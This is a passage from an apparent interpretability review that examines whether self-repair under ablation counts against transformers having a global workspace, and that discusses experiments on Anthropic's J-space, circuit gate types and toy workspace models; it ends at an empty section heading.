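To follow the recovery through the network, Garg and Beck ran the model on a damaged input and replaced its internal states with those from the undamaged input, one group of positions at a time. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and near the end of the network almost all of the effect came from the position that makes the prediction. The language models showed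 the same broad shift. This pattern shows which positions carry the effect of the damage at each depth. It would look much the same whether or not any head was compensating, because information about the sequence has to reach the final position either way.

Recovery in the number model did not depend on the attention patterns of any single layer. The researchers made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every earlier position. Averaged over the ten possible layers, accuracy with 10% of the numbers replaced was 95%, the same as without this change. If disrupting just one of the layers had brought accuracy to zero, the average would have dropped to about 85%. But the altered heads still passed on an average of the earlier positions, so this is a milder test than removing them.

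The recovered answers may not require the kind of repair that follows an ablation. In a sequence that rises by two, almost any pair of neighbouring numbers is enough to infer the rule, so a network that uses many pairs can lose some and still answer correctly without any component contributing more than usual. Garg and Beck call their subject "related but distinct" from self-repair after an ablation, and they did not measure whether any component's contribution rises to compensate for the damaged input.

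They also present the ability as emerging without any training on corrupted inputs. However, they trained both number models with dropout at a rate of 0.1. The training sequences were clean, but the models had to make predictions with random parts of their internal signals missing, which may have made them somewhat tolerant of damage.

One of their results bears on whether recovery is gradual. They moved the model's internal state at the final position in steps from its undamaged version towards its damaged one, and compared the change in the right answer's logit with a straight-line forecast. The forecast stayed fairly accurate when the model recovered, but when the model failed to recover, the error at the full distance was several times larger. This fits with recovery through gradual, proportional responses, but the failed cases may simply involve larger changes to the internal state,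 whose effects a straight line would predict less well in any network.

The gap widened with each step, from about twofold to fourfold, and Garg and Beck treat this as evidence against this explanation. However, the widening does not exclude larger changes as the cause. A difference in curvature alone would keep the ratio constant, since both errors would grow with the square of the distance, so the widening shows that the response is more complicated than that.

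A more direct test would apply the same kind of damage to the name circuit. An experimenter could misspell one mention of "Mary", confirm that the name movers write the name more weakly, and check whether the backup heads write it more strongly and the negative heads suppress it less. If the repair is a standing response, both should happen in proportion to how much the name movers weakened, even though nothing inside the model was altered.

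## The argument from self-repair against a single gate

Self-repair is an obvious difficulty for the view that a transformer has a global workspace. A workspace controls what the rest of the system can use, so a transformer with one should contain some part it cannot work without. But researchers have removed heads and layers one at a time, and the model has often given much the same answer.

No author seems to have set this argument out in full, although its parts appear separately. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that supplied it in the intact model or with the layers that compensate after its removal, but they do not connect the question with workspaces. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, hold that a genuine workspace must be "a necessary causal bottleneck" for the tasks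 that depend on it, but they do not draw on self-repair. Reconstructed from such parts, the argument runs:

1. If a single stage controlled whether some content could influence the output, disabling that stage would block the content.
2. Disabling any one attention head or layer mostly does not block the content.
3. So no head or layer is the gate.
4. If a transformer had a global workspace, one of its heads or layers would be the gate.
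5. So self-repair counts against reading a transformer as a global workspace.

A network with a single gate would also survive most single-layer removals, because most of its layers are not the gate. Chinchilla, for example, has 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers. If one of these 64 were a gate, the content could still get through after any one of the other 63 was removed. To conclude that no layer is the gate, researchers have to test every layer and find no exceptions. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer of a language model is catastrophic, so there is at least one exception.

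### What happens when a gate fails

If a gate is a relay, a part that content must pass through to reach the output, then disabling it blocks the content by definition. But a gate can also work by suppression, holding back everything except the content it selects. Removing this kind of gate lets through the selected content along with the content it was holding back.

This possibility matters because the theory includes selection by suppression. In the 1998 simulation by Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, workspace neurons amplify some inputs and extinguish others. Tait and colleagues expect a system whose selection process has failed to show indecision, oscillation or incoherent broadcasts rather than silence. Self-repair studies usually measure the logit of one token or the difference between two tokens' logits. An experimenter who removed a suppressing gate and measured only the correct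 token's logit might see no drop and conclude that the gate was dispensable.

The content must also need the workspace. In the same simulation, the network could name colours and read words without its workspace, and needed it only when the two conflicted. Anthropic reports a similar division in Claude, where blocking the candidate workspace removed higher-order functions but left ordinary conversation intact. It also reports that recalling simple facts does not involve this workspace. The prompts that McGrath and colleagues used, such as the one about Honus Wagner's sport, test this kind of recall. If Anthropic is right, the answer "baseball" might survive the loss of the whole workspace, so its survival after the loss of one layer is very weak evidence that no workspace exists.

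### Two suppliers and a gate

Suppose, though, that the gate is a relay and the task does need it. Two suppliers, A and B, each send the same answer to a gate, G, which passes it to the output. Each supplier has the value 1 when it works and 0 when an experimenter removes it. G is 1 if at least one supplier is 1, and the output equals G. In a second network, which has no gate, the suppliers write straight to the output, and either is enough to produce the answer.

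| Removed | Output with a gate | Output without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | no such part |

The two networks respond identically to every experiment on the suppliers, including removing both. The answer survives when A is removed, so A is not the gate, but this is no evidence about whether G exists. The dispute over whether B was contributing all along or started only when A was removed doesn't affect this conclusion.

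Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces problems of this kind to the theory of causation behind most ablation experiments. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, one event depends on another if it would happen with the other but not without it. When two causes are each sufficient for an effect, the effect depends on neither, so removing them one at a time can miss both. Testing for dependence is still right for a gate, because the output depends on a gate by definition, but it is a mistake to test A this way and draw a conclusion about G.

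There are other reasons to doubt that a transformer has a G among its heads. Mueller sees no prior reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of neurons or attention heads, because the number of routes between two parts of a network grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. For example, a signal going from a head in layer 3 of GPT-2 small to a head in layer 6 crosses two layers. At each one, it can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer by staying in the residual stream. Even without the MLP layers, that makes 13 × 13 = 169 routes, and any given head in between lies on only 13 of them. Some routes can carry much more than others, so the number of routes is a reason to think a bottleneck unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out.

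The best argument against a gate among the last layers probably comes from the architecture, and it would work just as well in a model that never repaired itself. A name mover's contribution to the logit of "Mary" stays in the final sum whatever the later layers do. A later head can cancel this contribution, but the contribution does not pass through it. So a component with a direct effect on the answer cannot have a later head or layer as its relay.

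A gate could still lie upstream of the suppliers. McGrath and colleagues removed attention outputs only at the final token position, so the computation at Wagner's name was unaffected. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda describes how a model processing "Michael Jordan" looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at the token "Jordan", before later text determines which fact is needed. Later attention heads fetch the relevant one. If the model treats Wagner the same way, attention layers 18 and 20 may both read from a single source. Removing layer 18 would then show that the model can do without one of these layers, but not what would happen without the source.

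Rushing and Nanda report something similar in the circuit that completes a name. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. They infer that both groups respond to a shared signal that a name still needs to be copied. The evidence is rough because their substitution amounts to zero-ablating every component between the two groups, which is a drastic change. But if they are right, the backups need whatever writes that signal in order to repair the circuit.

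### AND, OR and ADDER connections

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which several senders can feed one receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all its senders do. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER gate, each contributes its own amount and the receiver adds them up. ("Gate" here has its meaning from electronics, a rule for combining inputs, so a network can contain thousands of them.)

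Their example combines all three. A1 and A2 feed B1 through an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed B2 through an OR gate, and the output, C, is the sum of B1 and B2. If every A has the value 1, removals give these results:

| Removed | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A3 and A4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search that removes one part at a time finds A1 and A2 but misses A3 and A4. The opposite search runs the model on an altered sentence and restores one connection at a time to its value from the original sentence. Restoring a single OR connection turns the receiver back on, but restoring a single AND connection has no effect because the other is still missing. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify a connection as OR if only the restoring search finds it, AND if only the removing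 search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

Chen and colleagues tested the classification on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same receiver and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this result is partly built in, because they label a connection OR when the search that removes connections misses it.

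When the researchers matched their gates with the known roles of the heads, they found that almost all the OR connections into a receiver came from heads with the same role, while AND connections usually came from heads with different roles that had to work together. One would expect this pattern if backups supply the same content as the heads they replace. ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than AND or OR gates, which fits the finding that repair is usually incomplete. The number of connections found of each type depended heavily on the search method, so these counts cannot be used to estimate what share of the network is redundant.

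Ahmad and colleagues likewise note that searches based on removal miss components with OR redundancy. AND gates can cause the opposite error. In the example, B1 cannot work without A1, but A1 is only one of the two inputs B1 needs and does not control what else gets through. So a head is not necessarily a workspace, even if removing it blocks an answer.

Gong and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a self-repairing model has to describe both the circuit that operates in the intact model and how responsibility shifts when a circuit fails. That explanation could include a gate that every version of the circuit uses, or it could show that there is none.

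### How much gets through

Even where ablation is the right test, the evidence that content survives is uneven, and repair is usually partial. In Chinchilla's middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. In the true/false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, reversing one or two neurons removed about half of the margin. A single part can therefore matter a lot, but the argument against a gate requires only that some of the content survive the part's loss. If the part were the only way through, none would survive, so losing half the margin suggests that the part was influential but not a gate.

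Self-repair could not hide a true gate, because no other route could compensate for its loss. Researchers who remove each head or layer in turn should therefore notice the gate, provided the task requires it and they measure the right thing.

The parts that stand out in such searches are mostly early layers, which have large total effects. If the first layer's role is to help encode the tokens, all content depends on it, and it does not select among that content. For the other early layers, the argument has less evidence, because a measure of repair based on direct effects captures very little of what they pass on to later layers.

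Some individual heads may also be irreplaceable. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that the model does not seem to repair the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads. They suggest that the network has heads dedicated to these basic jobs because every prompt may require them. The evidence on induction heads is mixed, since joint removals by Gong and colleagues suggest that the task these heads perform has some redundancy. In any case, a head that only looks back one token is a poor candidate for a workspace, because Tait and colleagues require a workspace to serve at least two distinct functions, such as planning and reporting.

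The most serious gap is that the experiments don't show whether self-repair restores features inside the network. Rushing and Nanda studied only the repair of direct effects, which they call a strong limitation of their work, and McGrath and colleagues list this as an open question for the hydra effect. A workspace is supposed to make content available for many uses. If an experimenter removes attention layer 18 and "baseball" remains the most likely next word, the later layers may still have lost something they needed to use the fact in other ways.

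One could test this by removing the same layer while the model answers prompts that use the same fact differently, such as questions about Wagner's sport, the number of players on a team in that sport, and the equipment he used. If the model still named the sport but failed the questions that depend on inference from it, the layer would have mattered for the fact's general availability, even though the usual measure showed repair. If the model answered all of them correctly, the case against a gate in that layer would be much stronger.

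### A gate without a single location

The argument also assumes that a workspace would have to be a head or a layer. Nanda's review gives a reason to look for shared directions instead. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, the network benefits from representing it in one consistent direction at each layer, much as programmers agree on a common interface. A concept that only one circuit passes to one other circuit doesn't need a shared direction.

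A shared direction can be necessary even when every component that writes to it is individually dispensable. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the later layers respond to a concept whenever the first coordinate is at least 1. Components A and B each write (1, 0), so the stream holds (2, 0). Removing either one leaves (1, 0), and the later layers still respond. If the experimenter instead sets the first coordinate to zero, the later layers stop responding, even though A and B are working normally. Removing components one at a time would therefore not reveal that the later layers depend on the first coordinate.

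If the objection holds, removing a head or layer can't count as evidence against a workspace, so the claim that one exists needs another test that it could fail. The obvious test is to delete the proposed directions and compare the damage with that from deleting other directions of similar size.

Neuroscientists who defend the theory do not expect a workspace to be in one place either. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the human workspace as spread throughout the brain but denser in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. They also call it a bottleneck, in the sense that it can attend to only one representation at a time. A large, scattered population of cells can have this limit on capacity as easily as a small one. The argument from self-repair wrongly assumes that such a bottleneck must be in one place.

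If the workspace is distributed in this way, destroying a few of its neurons should weaken it without blocking any particular content, since other neurons carry the same content. Damage to a specialized processor should remove the kind of content that processor supplies. Only widespread damage, or damage that prevents the network from igniting, should cut off access altogether. However, damage to the structural bottleneck that Mashour and colleagues see in the core of the cortex should do more harm than the same amount of damage elsewhere. Neither version of the theory predicts that removing any one small part would shut down the whole system. We would expect an answer to survive the loss of one head if the network had a distributed workspace, but a network without a workspace would behave the same way.

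The prediction that does separate them is that removing certain groups of components together should do much more harm than removing other groups of the same size. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, describes a result of roughly this kind by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. In several model families, attention heads in the middle layers jointly carry information that they do not carry separately, while heads near the input and output are more redundant. Removing the middle group harms performance disproportionately. This shows that some groups of heads matter more than others, but not that the important group selects or broadcasts anything.

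Dehaene and Naccache see Anthropic's J-space as even less localized than the brain's workspace, since it consists of directions in units that also carry content outside the workspace. They think the brain probably evolved dedicated cells for its workspace, but that this difference is largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have conscious processing.

### The common exit

One stage of a transformer, the common exit, does block everything when disabled. At this stage, the model normalizes the final residual stream at the last position and converts it into logits. Mueller notes that one could treat the whole residual vector at the end of any layer as this sort of bottleneck.

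But the exit doesn't select among contributions, because every term enters the sum with the same weight. If one head adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball" and another adds 1.5 to the logit of "football", both contributions count in full. An unrelated output that raised the normalization divisor by 10% would reduce them to about 1.82 and 1.36, leaving their ratio unchanged. In a workspace, by contrast, admitting one content keeps others from having comparable influence.

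The exit also doesn't broadcast anything during the forward pass, because no attention head or MLP layer comes after it. The model uses its contents only to score the possible next tokens.

The model does, however, select a token from these scores and read it back in as part of the text, where every layer can use it at the next step. One might call this selection followed by broadcast. Dehaene and Naccache consider the loop somewhat important because it can link the current contents of the J-space to past and future output. Chandaria and colleagues consider it a very shallow form of recurrence. The selection also comes too late to determine which internal contents the layers share while computing that token. If the loop were the workspace, self-repair experiments would have little bearing on it, since they remove components within a single pass and leave the loop unchanged.

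### Capacity limits and competition in assessments from 2026

If necessity is a poor guide, one can ask directly whether a transformer limits what enters its shared representations and makes contents compete. Tait and colleagues turned global workspace theory into six markers and rated the models behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They treated each as a standard transformer, in some cases with a mixture-of-experts design that activates only some parts of the network for each token. All four received the same ratings:

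| Marker | Requirement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Global availability | many processes write to a shared state, and many use it | partial |
| Concurrency | these processes can work without waiting for one another | partial |
| Selection | some process chooses what enters and suppresses the rest | partial |
| Capacity limit | only a fixed number of items can enter at once | weak |
| Persistence | contents last until the system deliberately updates them | absent |
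| Goals | a goal shapes what enters and which action follows | absent |

They rated selection as partial because attention gives some information more influence than other information, but this weighting is soft and spread over many heads, and no separate coordinator suppresses what it rejects. They found no built-in rule limiting the number of items admitted, and were highly confident in rating capacity as weak for three of the four model families.

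The researchers based these ratings on the general design of transformers and did not intervene on any of the models. Their candidate workspace is the residual stream, which accepts whatever any layer adds, so a weak rating for capacity was almost inevitable. But a network could learn in training to restrict what it writes along certain shared directions, even though its design does not require this.

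Chandaria and colleagues first argue that because attention computes the relevance of all tokens in parallel, representations do not genuinely compete for a limited resource and no bottleneck forces a selection. They then qualify this in light of the J-space research, which reports limited capacity and an abrupt commitment to one reading of ambiguous input. They conclude that a network without feedback loops can still have some of these properties, but note that researchers dispute how far the label "workspace" is justified.

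Dehaene and Naccache list limited capacity as one of the ways the J-space resembles the human workspace. But the J-space is estimated to hold about 25 active concepts, well above the three or four items usually given for human working memory, although Dehaene and Naccache suspect that many of the 25 overlap. They also think all-or-none entry has not yet been fully demonstrated.

Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, rejects the comparison. He argues that a workspace needs parallel units that compete to submit information and then receive the winning content back, which he says is impossible in a standard transformer. He considers the J-space a working memory that keeps information available as it moves through the layers. He is right about feedback within a single pass, but he overstates the point about parallel units. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and his earlier paper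 with Rode and Bensemann treated them as a natural basis for many producers and consumers of shared information. Whether those heads compete remains uncertain.

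## What happens when a candidate workspace is removed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic deleted shared directions of the J-space, mainly in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that removing the J-space's most active contents brought performance on two-step reasoning close to zero but left several simpler tasks almost unchanged. One would expect this pattern if only some kinds of content had to pass through a gate. How far it supports that reading depends on how the researchers found the directions and what they left in the residual stream when they removed them.

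### How Anthropic found the J-space

Suppose an experimenter adds a very small vector to the residual stream at one layer and token position. The later layers carry the change forward, and the final stream shifts at that position and at the ones after it. For small changes the shift is proportional to the vector, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions in 1,000 texts. With h_l,t for the stream after layer l at position t, and h_final,t′ for the final stream at the same or a later position t′, the average is

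J_l = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Multiplying J_l by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. On average over many texts, moving the residual stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Averaging filters out effects that depend on context. For example, one direction might raise the score of "spider" by 0.3 in every text, while another raises it by 2 in half the texts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. Their average effects are 0.3 and 0, so the lens picks out the first direction, even though the second has a larger effect in each text.

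A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of token directions can usually reproduce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to vectors that can be built by adding positive amounts of only a few token directions, normally no more than 25. They chose that number by rebuilding real residual streams from token directions and counting how many directions improved the fit by more than random ones would. The median was about 25. Together these directions never explained more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

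The 25 active directions represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any moment across all the relevant layers, and one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole set appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. The J-space seemed to represent the category through its members.

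The researchers rescale the layers from 0 to 100 and place the workspace between about 38 and 92. Below layer 38 the lens returns mostly noise, and above 92 its output is mainly the next token. Several measurements change near these depths, such as how long a word stays at the top of the readout as the text continues. But most of these measurements use the lens, and the researchers cannot tell whether the first third of the model lacks this kind of content or holds it in a form the lens misses. They concede that they drew the upper boundary somewhat after the fact.

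*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the average Jacobian's strength comes from effects over short distances in the text and from a few positions with unusually strong connections, and treats the other pairs of positions as noise. The J-space may therefore mix words the model is about to use with concepts it keeps available for longer.

### Removing the ten most active directions

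Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active token directions at each position and deleted the residual stream's component along each one. They repeated this across a band of layers, using light, medium and heavy settings that covered different ranges. They did not remove directions for tokens that were among the ten most likely next tokens in the ordinary run, because doing so might simply have stopped the model from saying the answer.

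Two-hop questions suffered most. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to supply the word "spider" for itself. The intact model answered such questions almost perfectly, and under the heavy setting its accuracy fell to near zero. The full set of 14 tasks divided roughly as follows:

| Result of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| almost no change, even under the heavy setting | multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out |
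| score well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, a simple cipher, sonnets |

School mathematics problems fell in between. After the removal, the model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The written steps become part of the model's input, so it has less to keep in its internal state.

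Removing the J-space contents changed far fewer predictions on ordinary text than on two-hop questions. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the removal, the model produced fluent but generic text.

This selectivity is good evidence that the removal did more than disturb the model at random, though any disturbance may impair demanding tasks more than easy ones. As a control, the researchers also removed random directions. A random direction normally holds much less of the stream than one of the ten most active directions, so the control is informative only if both removals disturb the stream by a similar amount.

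Another difficulty is that some of the contrast between the tasks may come from the decision to spare likely outputs. In a sentiment task, the key concept is "positive" or "negative", which is also a likely output, so the removal leaves it alone at the point where the model answers. In a two-hop question, the key concept is "spider", which is not a likely output, so the removal can delete it. This probably does not explain all of the contrast, because trivia scores also fell, even though the answer should often have been among the protected tokens.

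The trivia result also complicates a claim in Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. Performance held up on multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options, whereas trivia questions require the model to produce it. It is hard to say whether a prompt like the one about Honus Wagner's sport is more like a multiple-choice question or a trivia question. The researchers deleted ten of about 25 directions at each position, minus the protected ones, although the summary describes the test as "deleting the J-space entirely". The tasks on which performance held up may have relied on some of the remaining directions.

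### Exchanging one concept for another

A swap is more precise than a removal. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the residual stream lay along the directions for two tokens, swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. On the question about legs, swapping the amounts for "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

The researchers used the same method to test which tasks depend on the J-space. They gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer on the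 first two tasks and hardly any on the other two. "Spanish" was about equally visible in the J-space in all four tasks, so its presence there did not mean that the model was using it for the task.

The researchers edited only the question in this experiment, so the model could still imitate the Spanish text. A second experiment avoided this problem by applying the swap at every position. The model read text with lines of a fixed width, and the swap changed any line length in the forties in the J-space to one in the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When it continued the text, it broke the lines in the same place as before. But no numbers had appeared in the J-space in that case, so the swap had almost nothing to change. The result shows that the model can keep a count outside the J-space and use it, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignores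 a count that is in the J-space.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. This suggests that the J-space does not merely hold a finished answer, since one answer would not fit all three questions. Swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials overall, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of 48 with numbers. They tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. This could be because the model computes those concepts elsewhere or because the token directions do not match the directions it uses.

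### When later layers write the concept back

A concept is only partly in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each hidden concept in 90 two-hop questions by averaging the stream over other prompts that implied the same concept. Only about 10 to 15% of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then exchanged one part of the vector at a time and counted how often the answer changed to match:

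| Part exchanged | J-space coordinates of the original concept | Answers that followed the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | exchanged | 61% |
| everything else | free to respond | 28% |
| everything else | held at their ordinary values | 6% |

The third row shows that most of the outside part's effect in the second row reached the answer through the J-space, not by a separate route. In this test, which the researchers call clamping, they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the ordinary run, and nearly four fifths of the outside part's effect disappeared. Later layers must have been reading the new concept from the outside part and writing it into the J-space, from which it affected the answer. Clamping had a similar effect when the model had to name an item it was thinking of. Exchanging the outside part put the new item among the five most likely answers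 in 5% of trials without the clamp and in none with it.

Removing a concept at one layer could therefore mislead an experimenter. Suppose one layer writes "spider" into the J-space and a much later layer uses it to look up the number of legs. If the experimenter deletes "spider" from the J-space just after it appears, most of the concept's representation remains in the residual stream, outside the J-space. A layer in between can read that representation and write "spider" back into the J-space before the later layer uses it. The model still answers 8, so the J-space seems unnecessary, even though the model used the restored "spider" to get the answer. The repair would then suggest that the model needed the J-space.

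The remaining 6% does not measure how much can bypass the J-space, because clamping keeps the original concept there at full strength and the outside part has to overcome its support for the old answer. If the J-space contributes 3 units of support and the outside part contributes 1 unit directly, swapping the outside part while clamping the J-space leaves the old answer ahead by 3 to 1 every time, even though a quarter of the support comes by another route. To test whether that route could work alone, an experimenter would have to delete the concept from the J-space, keep it out and then swap the outside part.

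The removal test comes close to this, because it left the outside parts in place and two-hop accuracy still fell to near zero when the removal covered enough layers. Together, the two experiments make a good case that the hidden step in these questions depends on the J-space. Neither would have been convincing alone, partly because the removal test also deleted much besides the concept in question.

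In a related experiment, the effect of removing a representation depended on which layers and which behaviour were tested. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" at layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. Removing "France" at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. Testing only the early removal with the first instruction would have suggested that the model did not use the early representation. The experiment does not show whether later layers restored that representation after it was removed.

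*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows the restoration more directly. One of the models studied, Ouro-2.6B, sends the residual stream through the same 48 layers four times. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept during the second pass only, the answer matching the new concept often rose towards the top and then sank again. In the failed trials, its median rank was 7 after the second pass and 44 after the fourth, by which point the original answer was back in first place. Swapping the concept in all the remaining passes changed 38% of answers, compared with 21% for the second pass alone.

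Removal in Ouro gave an even clearer result:

| Removed during the second pass only | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|
| the direction for the concept in the prompt | 42 of 42 |
| the ten directions that best describe the stream | 6 of 42 |

The later passes could restore one deleted direction, but not ten. Removing ten directions for random tokens left at least 87% of the answers intact, so the number of directions alone does not explain the damage. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once, so it may have less opportunity to restore deleted directions. Still, the experiment confirms that a removal can be too narrow as well as too brief.

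Gurnee and colleagues also disabled the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that most strongly and faithfully copied J-space content from one token position to another. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads at the same depths. But when they planted a concept in the stream and asked the model to report it, disabling the J-space heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. So the other heads did not compensate for this loss, and a researcher who looked only at next-token predictions would have concluded that the disabled heads barely mattered.

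### Ambiguous inputs and ignition

To look for something like ignition, the all-or-none entry that the neuronal version of the theory predicts, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was a mixture of two countries. They replaced the vector that normally represents the word at the start of the network with

(1 − α) × vector for country B + α × vector for country A

and raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps. They did this with 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as one about a place that someone's sister has always wanted to visit.

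At each layer they measured where the resulting stream lay on the line between its position for pure B (0) and its position for pure A (1). In the early layers the position changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38 it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched sharply at some value of α. Even at the mixture that was most ambiguous on average, the model usually settled on one country, and which one depended on the sentence. This measurement does not use the lens, so it is independent evidence for the lower boundary of the workspace.

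It is less clear that the J-space selects between the contents. The part of the stream outside the J-space also became decisive at around the same depth. The J-space part switched over a somewhat narrower range of α and reached its sharpest point earlier, but these are differences of degree. The test also makes two full-strength contents compete, so it does not cover ignition's other claim, that a single weak stimulus should either enter the workspace or fail to.

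Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such a test. They proposed showing the same picture at different contrasts to a model that accepts images. The J-space should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers should respond in proportion to the contrast. They also wanted to see whether the same borderline stimulus enters the J-space only some of the time. Their commentary grew out of an exchange with the Anthropic team, which added the ambiguous-word experiment after the commentary's first draft. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none choice, but they did not change their verdict on ignition.

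Their overall assessment is very favourable. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark and say that Claude clearly has many of the ingredients of conscious processing, as their theory defines it. They think one key difference is that a transformer largely lacks self-sustaining activity. They are also uncertain about the limit on capacity. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while it did arithmetic only moderately worsened its performance, whereas people show severe interference when two tasks need the workspace at once.

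One of their suggestions led to another removal experiment. People can learn that one stimulus predicts another without being aware of the link if the two overlap, but they seem to need awareness if a second or two separates them. To test a language model, the Anthropic team used word sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs the model's prediction of the last word when other words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent. This would fit the idea that the J-space keeps content available, although the model can also use attention to retrieve the first word directly.

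### A workspace that the network ignores

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) tested small language models that they had built with a workspace. The models' modules send messages to a shared store, the messages compete, and every module receives the result. The models therefore have the parts the theory requires, but training determines whether they use them.

In the main design, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to combine the two facts. Cutting the connection shows that a message matters, but not whether it contains the holder's name or the finished answer. To find out which, He and Wu replaced the message with one from a different story, chosen so that the two possibilities would produce different answers. In the original story, Jeff is in the room with the football, and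 Bill is at the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

| What the receiving module does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| ignores it | room |
| passes on the other story's finished answer | kitchen |
| looks up Bill in its own memory | hospital |

The four main models gave the third kind of answer in 97% of cases. They were using the content of the workspace as the theory predicts.

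Other models did not need the workspace. In one design, a single module could read all the facts, and the final output could also read the workspace. Two models of this kind answered every test question correctly. When He and Wu replaced everything the modules received from the workspace with zeros, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. When they supplied the workspace contents from another story instead, none of the 2,048 outputs changed, so the 31 errors probably came from the unnatural zeros and not from missing information. These networks had modules, competition and a broadcast, but the module that read all the facts could work out the answers on its own.

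Ablation can also make a workspace look unimportant when a model does use it. He and Wu gave two further models a second route between the modules and trained them so that either route was enough. When the workspace was zeroed, one model lost only 22 answers out of 512 and the other lost 6. Yet replacing the message in the workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones expected if the receiver combined the new message with its own knowledge, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The models had been using the workspace, but the second route compensated when it was removed. Self-repair creates the same problem for ablation in a transformer.

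Heavy damage from removing a workspace also doesn't show what the workspace does. Two models with the same design but different training data both failed without their workspace. In one, the workspace carried a finished answer, which the receiver repeated in 511 of 512 cases. In the other, the receiver combined the workspace's message with its own memory in all 512. Zeroing the workspace can also exaggerate how much a network needs the shared information. With the workspace zeroed, the main models correctly answered 21 to 27% of the questions that required both facts, although good guesses based on the receiver's memory alone would have been right 46 to 53% of the time.

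He and Wu call the J-space a natural next target for their method. The experiment that swapped France for China already partly resembles that method, because the answers combined the new country with whatever the question asked. However, the researchers inserted a word's direction instead of transplanting the representation the model had formed while reading about China. He and Wu did use their method on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at a point where it had to look up a name in a table of codes. Replacing the representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

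### Replications and objections

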